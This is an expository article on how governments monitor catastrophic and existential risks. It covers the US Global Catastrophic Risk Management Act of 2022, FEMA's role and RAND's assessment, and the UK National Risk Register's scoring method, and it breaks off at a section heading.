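# National government bodies for monitoring catastrophic and existential risks

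## What these bodies do and how they differ

A national body for monitoring catastrophic and existential risks is a government office, or an existing office given the duty by law, that deals with dangers that could kill much or all of humanity. Its staff try to work out what these dangers are, how likely each one is and whether that likelihood is changing, and they report to people who can act. The dangers usually include severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and threats from new technologies such as artificial intelligence (AI). Specialists somewhere in government already work on most of these. An all-hazards body, which assesses natural, accidental and deliberate dangers together, puts the specialists' findings side by side so that ministers can compare a pandemic with a volcanic winter and notice any danger that nobody is handling.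 Other bodies watch a single danger, such as climate change or advanced AI.

### Why ordinary disaster planning leaves extreme risks out

Disaster planners learn mostly from past disasters. Engineers can size a flood wall from records of how high a river has risen, but no such records exist for a catastrophe that has never happened. *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a United Nations briefing paper (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), argues that existing arrangements suit events of known frequency and manageable severity, but fail for worst cases that are new, fast-growing and global. It adds that the UN's reference list of 302 hazards appears to leave out some that researchers on global catastrophe often discuss, including AI.

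Societies can learn to manage an overfished sea because everyone sees the catch shrink year after year, but rare catastrophes give them no such practice. *The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) named this problem by contrast with the tragedy of the commons, in which people who share a resource use it up.

Governments neglect some dangers partly because they have no experience of them, but they also neglect dangers that experts have described to them. Boyd and Wilson (2021) point out in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks* that coronavirus pandemics were known as a "time bomb" after the SARS outbreak. New Zealand's pandemic plan nevertheless dealt with influenza, and its decision makers had not considered border closure and managed quarantine, the measures that worked best against Covid-19.

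Elections also weaken the incentive to prepare for rare disasters. A disaster with a 1 per cent chance of striking in any given year has about a 63 per cent chance of happening at least once in a century, but only about a 5 per cent chance during a five-year parliament. A government that pays for protection will therefore usually leave office before the protection is needed. David Spiegelhalter and Alexandra Freeman, who study risk communication at Cambridge, made this argument to the House of Lords select committee that produced *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), an inquiry into British risk planning. They added that the public may see preparation for a disaster that never comes as waste.

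Treasury accounting also favours the near term, because British officials discount future benefits when they appraise spending. At 3.5 per cent a year, £100 of damage avoided thirty years from now counts as about £36 today. Oliver Letwin, a former cabinet minister, told the committee that this method does not suit rare and extreme events. He also doubted that a minister for resilience would help, because no such minister would have the rank to make the Chancellor pay for something that is not happening. In the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), one committee member said that British thinking about risk had rarely extended beyond two years.

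Poor returns are probably not the explanation, because research cited by the committee found that the benefits of disaster risk reduction average about four times its cost. That average is presumably based on disasters common enough to measure, so it is weaker evidence about extreme ones.

Boyd and Wilson observe that for many threats that cut across departments, no person or organisation is accountable for the whole. Nuclear winter, the cold and dark that would follow if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight, looks like such a threat. Boyd and Wilson also note that governments pursue nuclear disarmament but do not plan for nuclear winter. A defence ministry is responsible for weapons and an agriculture ministry for crops, but neither is responsible for planning for the harvest failure that nuclear war could cause. Official documents divide the subject in a similar way. The 2024 National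 Preparedness Report by the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA, 2024) covers domestic preparedness and refers readers to the intelligence agencies' annual assessment for international threats. That division is sensible for most purposes, but a global catastrophe is likely to fall on both sides of it.

### Global catastrophic risk and existential risk

American law has the shortest definitions. Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale" and existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction.

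A danger can be catastrophic without being existential. If a new virus killed three in ten people everywhere, about 2.5 billion would die, and hospitals, trade and many governments would probably break down. This would be a global catastrophe. But more than five billion people would survive, and if they and their descendants could rebuild, the event would not be existential.

The statute sets no minimum number of deaths, and researchers who do set one disagree. Stauffer and colleagues require a loss of at least 10 per cent of the world's population, or a change in humanity's future course, with recovery still possible. They call the 10 per cent figure arbitrary and report that others prefer 25 per cent together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review article, notes a much less demanding proposal to count any disaster that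 kills 10 million people or costs 10 trillion dollars.

Covid-19 shows how much the choice of threshold matters. Stauffer and colleagues put its death toll at 6 to 20 million, so it may well meet the lower threshold but falls far short of the 10 per cent threshold, which is about 800 million deaths. (They say a global catastrophe would be at least 100 times larger than Covid-19, but at the top of their range the multiple is nearer 40.) An office that adopted the lower threshold would spend much of its time on events like the last pandemic, while one that adopted the higher threshold would work almost entirely on events that nobody alive has seen.

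Definitions of "existential" also vary. US law counts only human extinction. Stauffer and colleagues add the irreversible collapse of society worldwide, and Boyd and Wilson add the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. If a few million people survived indefinitely but never recovered cities or science, the outcome would be existential under both of these broader definitions but a global catastrophe under the US statute. The difference matters less in practice because the US duty covers both existential and global catastrophic risks.

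### Assessing, monitoring, reporting and preparing

When people say a government "monitors" catastrophic risk, they often mean one of four tasks. A government can do any one of them well and neglect the others.

Assessing a risk means estimating, at one point in time, how likely it is and what it would do. That depends on the hazard itself, on who and what is exposed to it, and on how vulnerable they are to harm. For example, in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, the American research organisation RAND summarises the evidence on AI, asteroid and comet impacts, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. It estimates likelihood and consequences where it thinks this is feasible, and considers whether each risk is likely to change over the next decade.

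Monitoring means measuring the same thing repeatedly to catch a change. It needs a risk indicator, a quantity that plausibly changes with the risk. Tim Stone, chairman of the Nuclear Industry Association, asked the House of Lords committee for a simple one, an annually updated two-page summary of the remaining useful life of nationally significant assets such as dams and power stations. A single assessment isn't monitoring, even if it contains a forecast, because nobody goes back to check whether the forecast is coming true. Congress seems to have recognized this, since the U.S. Code requires an assessment and separately calls for proposals on how the government might assess these risks on an ongoing basis.

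More immediate monitoring warns of a particular event. Britain would have about 12 hours' notice of a severe solar storm, which could damage power grids and satellites, but forecasters would learn whether it was going to hit hard only 15 to 30 minutes before it arrived. Such warnings help operators protect equipment from an imminent storm, but a finance ministry can't use them to tell whether the country has grown more dependent on satellites since last year.

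Reporting means delivering findings to someone. A reporting duty is a legal obligation to deliver a specific report to a specific recipient by a set date. Without one, good analysis can go unread. When Boyd and Wilson wrote, New Zealand had a national risk register of about 42 risks, which they complained the public could not examine.

Preparing covers stockpiles, plans, exercises, trained staff and stronger infrastructure. Britain before Covid-19 is the standard example of why preparing should not be confused with assessment. For a decade the government had ranked a pandemic among its highest-priority security risks, yet the House of Lords committee found the country plainly unprepared. Poor assessment was also part of the problem, as the government had projected 100 deaths from a novel infectious disease. But the high ranking evidently did not produce readiness by itself, and the committee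 concluded that even a sophisticated assessment is of little value without corresponding practical measures.

### The design choices

Bodies that carry out some or all of these tasks differ in nine main respects.

| Design choice | What a government has to decide |
| --- | --- |
| Scope | All hazards together, or one kind of danger |
| Place in government | A ministry, the office of the head of government, or parliament |
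| Independence | Who appoints and funds the body, and whether ministers can alter its findings |
| Legal basis | A statute, or an executive decision that a successor can reverse |
| Frequency of reports | Every year, every ten years, or only on request |
| Recipient | Ministers, named committees, or the whole legislature |
| Publicity | Full publication, a shortened public version, or secrecy |
| Power to demand data | Whether departments and companies must hand over what the body asks for |
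| Duty to respond | Whether the government must answer a report, and by when |

Which risks a body should cover depends partly on how closely they interact. Stauffer and colleagues identified ten of the UN's 302 hazards as capable of escalating into a global catastrophe, using a literature review, 254 responses to an expert survey and two rounds of consultation. They treated climate change and AI separately, as processes that could make many of the other dangers worse. AI might help someone engineer a pathogen, for instance, so an AI office would need some knowledge of biology, and a pandemic office some knowledge of computer science, however a government divided responsibilities between them.

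A body inside government is less independent than one at arm's length, but Boyd and Wilson warn that an unsupportive government can render the first powerless and ignore or abolish the second. Establishing a body by statute gives it some protection, since repealing a law takes more effort than letting a committee lapse. The British government suspended the National Security Council's subcommittee on threats, hazards, resilience and contingencies in July 2019, months before Covid-19 emerged. In New Zealand, the chief science adviser's series of reports on risk stopped after the adviser's term ended and the government changed.

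A standing body also differs from an inquiry in frequency and permanence. The House of Lords' *Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee* took oral evidence from 85 witnesses, published its report on 3 December 2021 and, according to its page, ceased to exist on publication. The government responded to the report. A duty to respond does not oblige ministers to agree or to spend anything.

Secrecy affects the quality of the work as well as the public's view of it. The British government classifies its full National Security Risk Assessment. Ian Lisk, who chaired the partnership of public bodies that reviews the assessment's natural hazards, told the House of Lords committee that some of those bodies lacked the clearance to check the whole process. There is a case for withholding details of malicious threats, because attackers could use published weaknesses. That case is weaker for estimates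 of volcanic risk, which seem much harder to exploit.

### Compute, training and inference

Access to data raises a different difficulty when private companies hold it, as they do for advanced AI. Governments might ask those companies for figures on compute, the amount of calculation that computer chips perform to build or run an AI system. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A modern AI model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, the developer runs a vast quantity of text or other data through the model and keeps adjusting the parameters to improve its outputs. Training compute is the total number of FLOP this takes. Inference is the use of the model afterwards, when the parameters normally stay fixed. For a model that uses all its parameters every time, a common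 rule of thumb is that training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training data, and inference takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token processed. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data would therefore need about 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Writing a 1,000-token answer would need about 2 × 10^14 FLOP, so inference would match training compute after about 30 billion such answers. Users can often get a better answer to a hard problem by using more inference compute to have the model work through many intermediate steps.

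### Four designs

In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Secretary of Homeland Security, in coordination with the head of FEMA, to send Congress an assessment of catastrophic and existential risks every ten years. The British government keeps a national risk register, a regularly revised list of serious risks that scores each one's likelihood and impact. Boyd and Wilson propose that New Zealand create a commissioner for extreme risks, who would examine the dangers independently of the ministries and report to parliament. A separate body for advanced AI, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tests AI models for a government.

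## A periodic assessment led by emergency managers in the United States

In the United States, the officials who deal with hurricanes are also responsible for assessing global catastrophic risk. The 2022 Act requires an assessment every ten years and assigns it to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the Administrator of FEMA, an agency within the Secretary's department. It created no new office for this work.

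### Why give the job to emergency managers

Survivors of a volcanic winter, a nuclear war or a severe pandemic would need much the same things, although these disasters have different causes and each needs its own experts. The U.S. Code lists these "basic needs" as food, water, shelter, basic communications, sanitation and health services, and public safety. Emergency managers would have to supply them after the ordinary systems had failed. If they also run the assessment, they learn which failures to plan for, and they have a practical reason to ask how long a region could feed itself or which hospitals would still have power.

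FEMA's history supports this argument. Until 1979 no single federal body coordinated the response to disasters. The National Governors' Association asked for one in 1977, and President Carter created FEMA, which he soon directed to prepare for emergencies of all kinds and sizes. Presidents have since used it for much more than storms and floods. *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026), a Congressional Research Service study, covers incidents outside the Stafford Act, the main US disaster-relief law. FEMA deployed for eleven such incidents in 2022 and 2023. Deanne Criswell, a former head of the agency, attributed this to its skill at coordinating other organisations.

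An all-hazards assessment arguably needs skill in coordinating departments more than it needs new scientists. In *Ignoring global catastrophic risk threatens American national security* (2022), former members of Congress Carson and Rogers urged Congress to pass the bill. They pointed out that the health department already prepared for pandemics, NASA tracked asteroids, the State Department worked on arms control and the Pentagon was building expertise on emerging technology. But the government had never combined this work into a single assessment. A new agency would have had to hire its own specialists or borrow them from these agencies, many of which already work with FEMA.

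The obvious weakness of having emergency managers lead the assessment is that they know much more about what follows a disaster than about how likely a nuclear war is or what an advanced AI system might do. For the first assessment, Homeland Security and FEMA commissioned RAND, which runs a federally funded research centre for the department. Commissioning research is legitimate, but here the emergency managers mainly requested the study, advised on the questions and received the results. This weakens the claim that the people who must cope with a catastrophe are the ones assessing it.

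### What changed between the Senate bill and the law

Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the bill, S. 4488, in June 2022. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs adopted a revised text by voice vote in August, according to its report on the bill, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022). The committee reported the bill to the full Senate on 13 December. Ten days later, a lighter version became law as part of the annual defence authorization act.

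The revised text, the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), would have put the President in charge and required the President to set up an interagency committee on global catastrophic risk within 90 days of enactment. A senior representative of the President and FEMA's Deputy Administrator for Resilience would have co-chaired it. Under the 2022 Act, the Secretary and the Administrator coordinate with "senior designees" of a list of officials instead of through a committee, and the Act leaves open whether those designees ever meet as a group.

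| | S. 4488 as reported | The 2022 Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must deliver the assessment | The President | The Secretary of Homeland Security, in coordination with FEMA's Administrator |
| How agencies work together | Interagency committee with two co-chairs | Coordination with officials' designees |
| First report, and cycle | Within one year, then every ten years | The same |
| Contents | Ten matters | Nine matters |
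| Forecast of whether risk will rise or fall | Next 30 years | Next 10 years |
| Recipient | Congress | Four named committees |
| Secrecy | Unclassified, with an optional classified annex | No rule |
| Continuity-of-government report | Within 180 days of the assessment | None |
| Catastrophic incident annex | Required, public, no deadline | Required, no deadline, no rule on publication |
| Exercise to test the annex | Within a year of the annex, led by Homeland Security | Within a year of the annex, led by FEMA's Administrator |
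| Report after the exercise | Within a year of the exercise | The same |

The membership lists in the bill and the Act are mostly identical. Both include the national security adviser, the White House science office, the departments of State, Justice, Energy, Health, Commerce, Interior, Treasury and Defense, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and agencies such as NASA and the Environmental Protection Agency. The bill had 18 numbered entries for named officials, and the Act has 16. The removal of Homeland Security and FEMA is only a formal change, because they run the process under the Act. Congress also added the Secretary of Transportation and made two substantive removals, the entry for the chair of the Federal Reserve and the entry for the heads of national intelligence (the Director of National Intelligence and the Director of the National Intelligence Council).

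The removal of the intelligence chiefs probably matters most. The National Intelligence Council had already warned about runaway AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war in a 2021 report on global trends, which Carson and Rogers quoted at length. Congress also deleted the closest thing to monitoring in the bill, a review of how well intelligence collection and early-warning systems could detect particular threats. It was the only item in the bill's table of contents that dealt with detection. The Federal Reserve was removed too, and in a smaller parallel change, the Act's planning provisions dropped finance from the sectors a catastrophe might disable. The Secretary can still invite either institution, because the list ends with a general clause covering any other stakeholders the Secretary and the Administrator think appropriate.

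A change to the definitions also brings the law closer to ordinary emergency management. In the bill, a "global catastrophic and existential threat" had to be capable of significantly harming or destroying civilization worldwide, or of causing human extinction. The U.S. Code now also counts a threat that could cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure". Read literally, that includes an attack that disabled the American power grid without affecting the rest of the world. An assessor could therefore cite the text to justify spending most of a report on cyberattacks and blackouts.

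### What each report must contain

The Secretary's report has to cover nine matters:

1. Expert estimates of cumulative global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences.
2. Analyses of the most worrying specific threats, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences where these are "reasonably feasible and credible", and an account of the uncertainties.
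3. A comprehensive list of potential threats, including very unlikely ones.
4. Technical assessments and explanations for lay readers of what each risk is like and what drives it.
5. An explanation of what limits the Secretary's ability to assess the risks, and how research, money or new powers could help.
6. A forecast of whether and why the risk is likely to rise or fall significantly in the next 10 years, in words and in numbers.
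7. Proposals for how the government could assess these risks better on an ongoing basis.
8. Recommendations for legislation to support that work.
9. Anything else the Secretary considers appropriate.

"Cumulative" in the first item seems to mean all the dangers taken together, since the fifth item contrasts assessing risk "cumulatively" with assessing it "for particular threats". A combined figure can show Congress a total risk that could go unnoticed if specialist agencies each reported a small number for their own danger. For example, if six independent dangers each had a 1 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe within 30 years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99^6, or just under 6 per cent.

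The combined figure is also harder to produce. The Secretary may omit an estimate for a single threat if it isn't feasible or credible. Oddly, there is no such exception for the combined estimate, although it has to be built from the single ones. RAND's assessment includes a section explaining why it did not focus on probabilities.

The 30-year horizon is long enough for rare events to add up to a noticeable probability. The 10-year horizon matches the interval between reports, so the next authors can in principle check each forecast at about the time it ends. The bill's 30-year forecast would have run through two further reports. Shortening it was arguably an improvement, because a forecast for the coming decade is easier to get right and much easier to score.

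While preparing the report, the Secretary must regularly consult experts on each of the main dangers, from pandemics to emerging technologies. The bill had specified experts from universities, companies and non-governmental organisations, but the Act lets the Secretary choose where the experts come from.

The first report was due by 23 December 2023. The second is due in December 2033, on the natural reading of "every 10 years thereafter". Ten years is a reasonable interval for supervolcanoes, because the facts about them change slowly. It is a long time for nuclear risk, which leaders can raise or lower within weeks, and for AI, where developers may be using many times more compute by the next report.

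Four committees receive the report: Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs in the Senate, Transportation and Infrastructure in the House, and Armed Services in both chambers. Transportation and Infrastructure is a sensible choice because it oversees FEMA's disaster powers. The committees that handle health, science, energy and intelligence aren't entitled to the report, so members who supervise pandemic research or AI policy would have to find it themselves. The Act doesn't require publication either, though the bill would at least have made the main report unclassified.

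### The annex, the exercise and the follow-up report

Alongside the assessment, the U.S. Code requires the Secretary to add an annex to each of the Federal Interagency Operational Plans, the standing documents that describe how federal agencies will work together in an emergency. The annex must contain a strategy for the health, safety and general welfare of civilians in a catastrophic incident. The strategy has to cover people's basic needs, coordination with states, tribes, companies and charities, and agreements with allied countries to provide relief. It must also encourage households and towns to manage without government help for a time.

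In preparing the annex, planners must assume that a disaster has disabled several levels of critical infrastructure, possibly including transport, communications, energy, healthcare and water, and that state and local governments are equally affected or largely unable to function. They must also assume that the emergency exceeds what can be handled under the Stafford Act, and that the armed forces are too busy with a war or otherwise unable to send much help. Ordinary American disaster plans rely heavily on working state governments and, in the worst cases, on the military. A planner who took these assumptions seriously would have to build a new plan around what households, neighbours and foreign governments could provide.

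The annex is less ambitious in other respects. Its trigger is a "catastrophic incident", which the Act defines as a disaster causing extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption in "an area", so a severe earthquake would qualify. The Act also does not require the Secretary to use the assessment of global catastrophic risk when writing the annex.

The bill would have required the President to report, within 180 days of the assessment, on whether plans for continuity of government would hold up against the risks it described. These arrangements, which include protected bunkers and emergency communication networks, keep essential federal functions going after an attack or disaster. The report would have included a budget proposal, a review of gaps in technology and a plan to involve senior leaders in more exercises. Carson and Rogers called the continuity arrangements the "last line of defense"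 and treated reviewing them as one of the bill's two critical steps. Congress dropped the requirement, which was the only formal way the assessment would have forced a change in planning.

The exercise and the follow-up duties are still law, although the Code prints them as notes under the annex section instead of as separate sections. Within one year of the annex's completion, FEMA's Administrator must lead an exercise to test the strategy. Within a year of the exercise, the Secretary must send Congress an after-action report and describe the work done on the strategy. The Secretary must also recommend steps to improve readiness and any new powers that agencies need, and may include these recommendations in the same report.

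All of these dates depend on when the Secretary adds the annex, which has no deadline. The exercise is due within a year of that addition, and the due date for the after-action report depends on when the exercise takes place. If the Secretary never adds the annex, the later deadlines never take effect.

The gap dates from the committee stage. As introduced in June 2022, S. 4488 gave the President one year to send Congress a strategy and another 90 days to issue a plan for carrying it out. The committee's revision turned the strategy into an annex, removed its deadline and deleted the separate implementation plan. It also required the assessment to be repeated every ten years instead of done once.

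### What has happened since 2022

The first assessment appeared about ten months late. RAND's newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) announced it on 31 October 2024. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, described it as the work of the Department of Homeland Security and called it an excellent starting point. Its legal status is less clear. RAND stated that the assessment's results did not necessarily reflect the department's official opinion or policy, and that the analysis would be useful "in informing FEMA's response" to the Act, which suggests a separate government response was still to come. There appears to be no public record of the Secretary formally sending a report to the four committees, though departments often deliver such reports without announcing them.

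Some of the nine items are questions that only the government can properly answer. RAND described the evidence on six dangers and recommended research, but it can't say on the Secretary's behalf what powers the Secretary lacks, or commit the administration to asking Congress for new laws. If RAND's report is the whole response, Congress has a careful study, but no official has adopted it.

There seems to be no published annex and no public record of an exercise to test one. This is only weak evidence that the annex was never completed, since the Act lets the Secretary keep it private. But if it had been completed soon after the law passed, an exercise would have been due by 2024 or 2025, and the large federal exercises of recent years had other stated purposes.

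FEMA runs a National Level Exercise every two years. In 2022 it simulated an earthquake and tsunami in the Pacific Northwest. According to Legis1, a political news service summarising work by the Congressional Research Service, the 2024 exercise combined a hurricane in Hawaii with cyberattacks on Guam. The current exercise began in April 2026 and will finish in 2027. In its scenario, a transnational terrorist organisation has helped cyberattackers damage critical infrastructure. This overlaps with the annex's assumptions about failed power and communications, so FEMA could perhaps use the exercise to test parts of such a strategy. However, Legis1 links the exercise to presidential security memorandums and the administration's priorities, and does not mention the 2022 Act.

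Even if FEMA had tested the strategy, outsiders might not know how well it worked. The Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* (2024) notes that reports on these exercises are not public. The after-action report under the 2022 Act would at least have to go to Congress. The Congressional Research Service also records that FEMA's Administrator cancelled most of the 2020 exercise because the agency was busy with Covid-19.

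The same pressure affects the assessment. In 2023, when the first report was due, FEMA provided assistance for 84 presidentially declared emergencies and major disasters. Nobody has shown that this workload caused the delay, but an agency managing that many disasters will find it easy to postpone a study of events that may not happen for centuries. This is a lasting disadvantage of giving the job to emergency managers.

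### FEMA reform and the closure of USAID

FEMA has been under threat for most of the period since the assessment came out. President Trump, who called for an end to the agency in its existing form, set up a FEMA Review Council in January 2025. At about the same time, he dismissed every member of the National Advisory Council, which Congress had created to advise FEMA's Administrator. The Review Council approved its final report on 7 May 2026. Its proposals would not dismantle the agency, as PBS's *Trump-appointed FEMA review board reveals recommendations for changing the agency* (2026) reported, but would reduce the number of disasters that qualify for federal help.

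The Congressional Research Service summarised the Council's main recommendations. States would face higher damage thresholds before receiving aid to rebuild public facilities, and would get lump sums instead of reimbursement for each project. FEMA would have fewer staff, with more of them outside Washington. The President could make some of these changes alone but would need Congress for others. The Council wanted the changes phased in over two to three years. None of the summarised recommendations concerns the 2022 Act.

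They could still affect it. The NSDA's *FEMA Review Council Releases Report* (2026) lists standards for catastrophic planning and exercises among the proposals. In a briefing that month, the Nevada Office of Emergency Management (2026) understood the Council to mean that states should expect FEMA's help "only for truly significant events", with an emphasis on emerging threats, supply chains and continuity of government. If FEMA left ordinary floods to the states, it would have more time for disasters that no state could handle, which would serve the purposes of the 2022 Act.

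Whether FEMA can free time for catastrophes depends on staff and on what the states can do without it. In December 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, examined preparedness assessments from ten states that had recently suffered major disasters. The states reported that they could meet between 12 and 90 per cent of their own response targets. Six of them used FEMA grants to pay for between 42 and 74 per cent of their emergency management workforce. If that money shrank, the least prepared states would probably need federal help more often, and FEMA would keep spending the time it had hoped to free on helping them.

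FEMA has also lost staff. Democrats on the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee put the loss at more than 5,000 full-time employees since January 2025. That count is partisan, but GAO's *FEMA Workforce* (2026), published in August, warned that staff cuts and a lack of planning may affect the agency's readiness for its mission. It recommended that FEMA issue a strategic plan with clear goals and adopt a proper process for workforce planning, and the department agreed. FEMA is unlikely to assign many people to the annex while it is still working out how many it needs for the next hurricane season.

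Congress's own proposals range from strengthening FEMA to abolishing it and giving the money to states. The one with the most support is H.R. 4669, which a House committee approved by 57 votes to 3 in September 2025. By May 2026 no senator had introduced a matching bill. *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026), an overview by the Congressional Research Service, explains that the bill would take FEMA out of the Department of Homeland Security and make it an independent agency with cabinet-level status. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2025) kept "catastrophic incidents" in the draft's statement of FEMA's mission.

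If FEMA became independent, its Administrator would rank closer to the cabinet secretaries whose help the assessment requires, and could more easily get senior people to take it seriously. But the 2022 Act assigns the report and the annex to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Unless Congress amended it, those duties would presumably stay with the department, while the exercise and the emergency managers went with FEMA. The funding might stay behind too, because the department's Science and Technology Directorate sponsored RAND's study. H.R. 4669 would transfer some of the Secretary's functions to the Administrator and require the Administrator to recommend further legislation to complete the separation, so there is an opportunity to settle the matter if the 2022 Act is not overlooked.

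The Act lists officials whose designees must take part, including the Administrator of the US Agency for International Development (USAID). The Trump administration closed USAID in 2025 and moved its remaining aid programmes to the State Department. Legally this is a small problem, because the Secretary of State is already on the list and the general clause allows the Secretary of Homeland Security to bring in whoever now runs foreign aid.

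The practical loss is larger, because USAID had staff abroad who worked on disease outbreaks and food shortages. Such staff would be useful in assessing how a catastrophe might spread between countries and in writing the part of the annex on allied governments and relief goods. The first assessment came out before USAID closed, so the loss will affect the report due in 2033 and the annex, if it is still unwritten.

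### What the law leaves without an owner, a budget or a consequence

The Act makes the Secretary answerable for the report. The four committees can question the Secretary in a way that they cannot question a President, so the law may be better than the bill on this point. Responsibility is hard to trace below the Secretary. The Act does not create a post, an office or a chair, and nobody has to do anything about global catastrophic risk between reports. If RAND's staff move on, Homeland Security may well have to start again in the early 2030s with people who have never produced such a report.

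The Act does even less to make anyone responsible for the results. The seventh and eighth items call for proposals and recommendations, but no one has to accept, reject or even answer them. The Act also states that it gives the Secretary no new authority except to "coordinate and facilitate" the assessments and reports. The Secretary can therefore ask the Department of Energy for its view of nuclear risks but cannot order it to reply, and has no power under this law to demand information from an AI company. Under the bill, a representative of the President would have co-chaired the committee, and a department can ignore a request from another department more easily than one from the White House.

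The Act provides no money. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that S. 4488 would not affect direct spending. It did not estimate the relevant costs, which are discretionary and include staff time, research contracts and exercises. Supporters can fairly say that the work needed no new bureaucracy, but it has to be paid for each time out of budgets that also serve current disasters.

The Act sets no consequence for late reports. The first report came ten months after the deadline, and the Act did not require the Secretary to explain the delay, send an interim version or submit to an audit. The annex has no deadline.

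Defenders of the law can reply that only a light mandate was likely to pass. The committee sent its bill to the Senate three weeks before that Congress ended, when a separate law on an unfamiliar subject had little chance. Attaching it to the defence act solved the problem of time, but provisions added to a large bill at the last moment usually have to be uncontroversial. Other committees and the White House had more to object to in a presidential committee with a 90-day deadline and a review of secret continuity plans than in a report by an existing department.

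This is plausible but unproven. The full bill had sponsors from both parties and passed its congressional committee on a voice vote, so there is no sign of strong opposition at that stage. The committee's report describes the full bill and gives no indication that it would be cut. A better defence of the cuts may be that the interagency committee they removed would not have achieved much. Congress had established the National Advisory Council by law, but the President still dismissed all its members in a day. An interagency committee that depended on presidential interest could have stopped meeting just as easily, whereas the duty to report in 2033 remains law whoever is in office.

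The defence may explain why Congress gave up the committee and the continuity review, but it does not explain why the annex has no deadline. The committee had dropped the deadline months earlier in its own revision. Congress could restore it by adding a single sentence to any of the FEMA bills now under consideration.

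## Catastrophic risks inside a regular national risk register

British officials published new editions of the National Risk Register in August 2023, January 2025 and July 2026, while the next American assessment under the 2022 Act isn't due until 2033. The British register covers floods, terrorist attacks and power cuts as well as pandemics, so global catastrophes are only a small part of it. But emergency planners already use it, so adding a danger to the register brings it to the attention of all of them.

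### Why put catastrophes in a register

Frequent revision can correct a large mistake quickly. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025) put a failure of the water supply in the lowest of five impact bands. Eighteen months later, officials moved it to the highest. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) explains that further analysis had found much more serious effects on essential services than they had expected. On a ten-year cycle, planners might have relied on the wrong score into the 2030s. The correction also shows that a published score can be badly wrong even for a service as familiar as drinking water.

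Under the UK's lead government department model, every risk has a responsible department, even between editions of the register. The department that handles a subject day to day must identify the serious risks in it and make sure that plans for response and recovery exist. Members of parliament therefore know which minister to question about a missing plan. The American law does not give anyone this continuing responsibility.

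The register also reaches people whose job is to act on it. *Building resilience* (Royal Academy of Engineering), a review of the government's method, describes how departments and local resilience forums turn the register's scenarios into response plans. The forums bring together the emergency services and other local responders, and write registers for their own areas. England has 38 forums and Wales has four, and Scotland and Northern Ireland have similar bodies. Someone who persuaded the government to add a volcanic winter to the national register would reach all these planners at once, without having to create an agency.

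The government also prepares for unlisted dangers by building general capabilities to handle consequences such as mass casualties, contaminated land and the loss of essential services. However, it tests these capabilities against planning assumptions that describe reasonable worst-case scenarios, so it could pass its own tests and still be overwhelmed by a catastrophe ten times larger than anything in those assumptions.

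### From the classified assessment to the public register

The register is the public version of the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), a classified document for officials and local resilience forums. Officials first ask experts in government, universities and industry which risks to include. A risk qualifies if it could do substantial harm at national level and is acute, meaning that it is a discrete event that calls for an emergency response. The department responsible for the subject then owns the risk and estimates its likelihood and impact.

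It is harder to decide who is responsible for a risk that falls between departments, as nuclear winter does. For the risks it calls catastrophic, the UK Government (2025) has described central plans that divide the work between the lead department and the Cabinet Office, which coordinates departments. Those plans help once a risk is on the list, but they don't require anyone to propose new ones.

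The owner then writes a reasonable worst-case scenario. Official instructions, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), call for a "challenging yet plausible" version of the risk, based on material such as intelligence reports, data or historical precedent. If one department described a typical flood and another the worst cyberattack it could imagine, ministers could not compare the two risks.

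Next, the owner estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for malicious risks such as terrorism. For a malicious risk, analysts weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the vulnerability of their targets.

Officials give each risk a score from 0 to 5 for its harm to human welfare, behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. They then combine these seven scores into one overall impact score. The published register includes the likelihood bands and some examples of the impact bands.

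| Score | Likelihood within the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Independently chaired panels of government and outside experts then challenge the owner's work. Finally, officials plot the scores on a grid of likelihood against impact.

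The government assesses the likelihood of malicious risks over two years and of other risks over five, so the two aren't quite comparable, although it says that using the same scale for both allows like-for-like comparison. A 10 per cent chance is about 5 per cent a year over two years, but about 2 per cent a year over five. A terrorist attack and a flood could therefore appear in the same box even though the attack was more than twice as likely in any given year.

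To maintain secrecy, officials also combine some sensitive risks and publish only the group's average score. This can obscure extreme risks, since several modest attacks can lower the average for a group that includes a devastating one.

### Scoring an outbreak of a new disease

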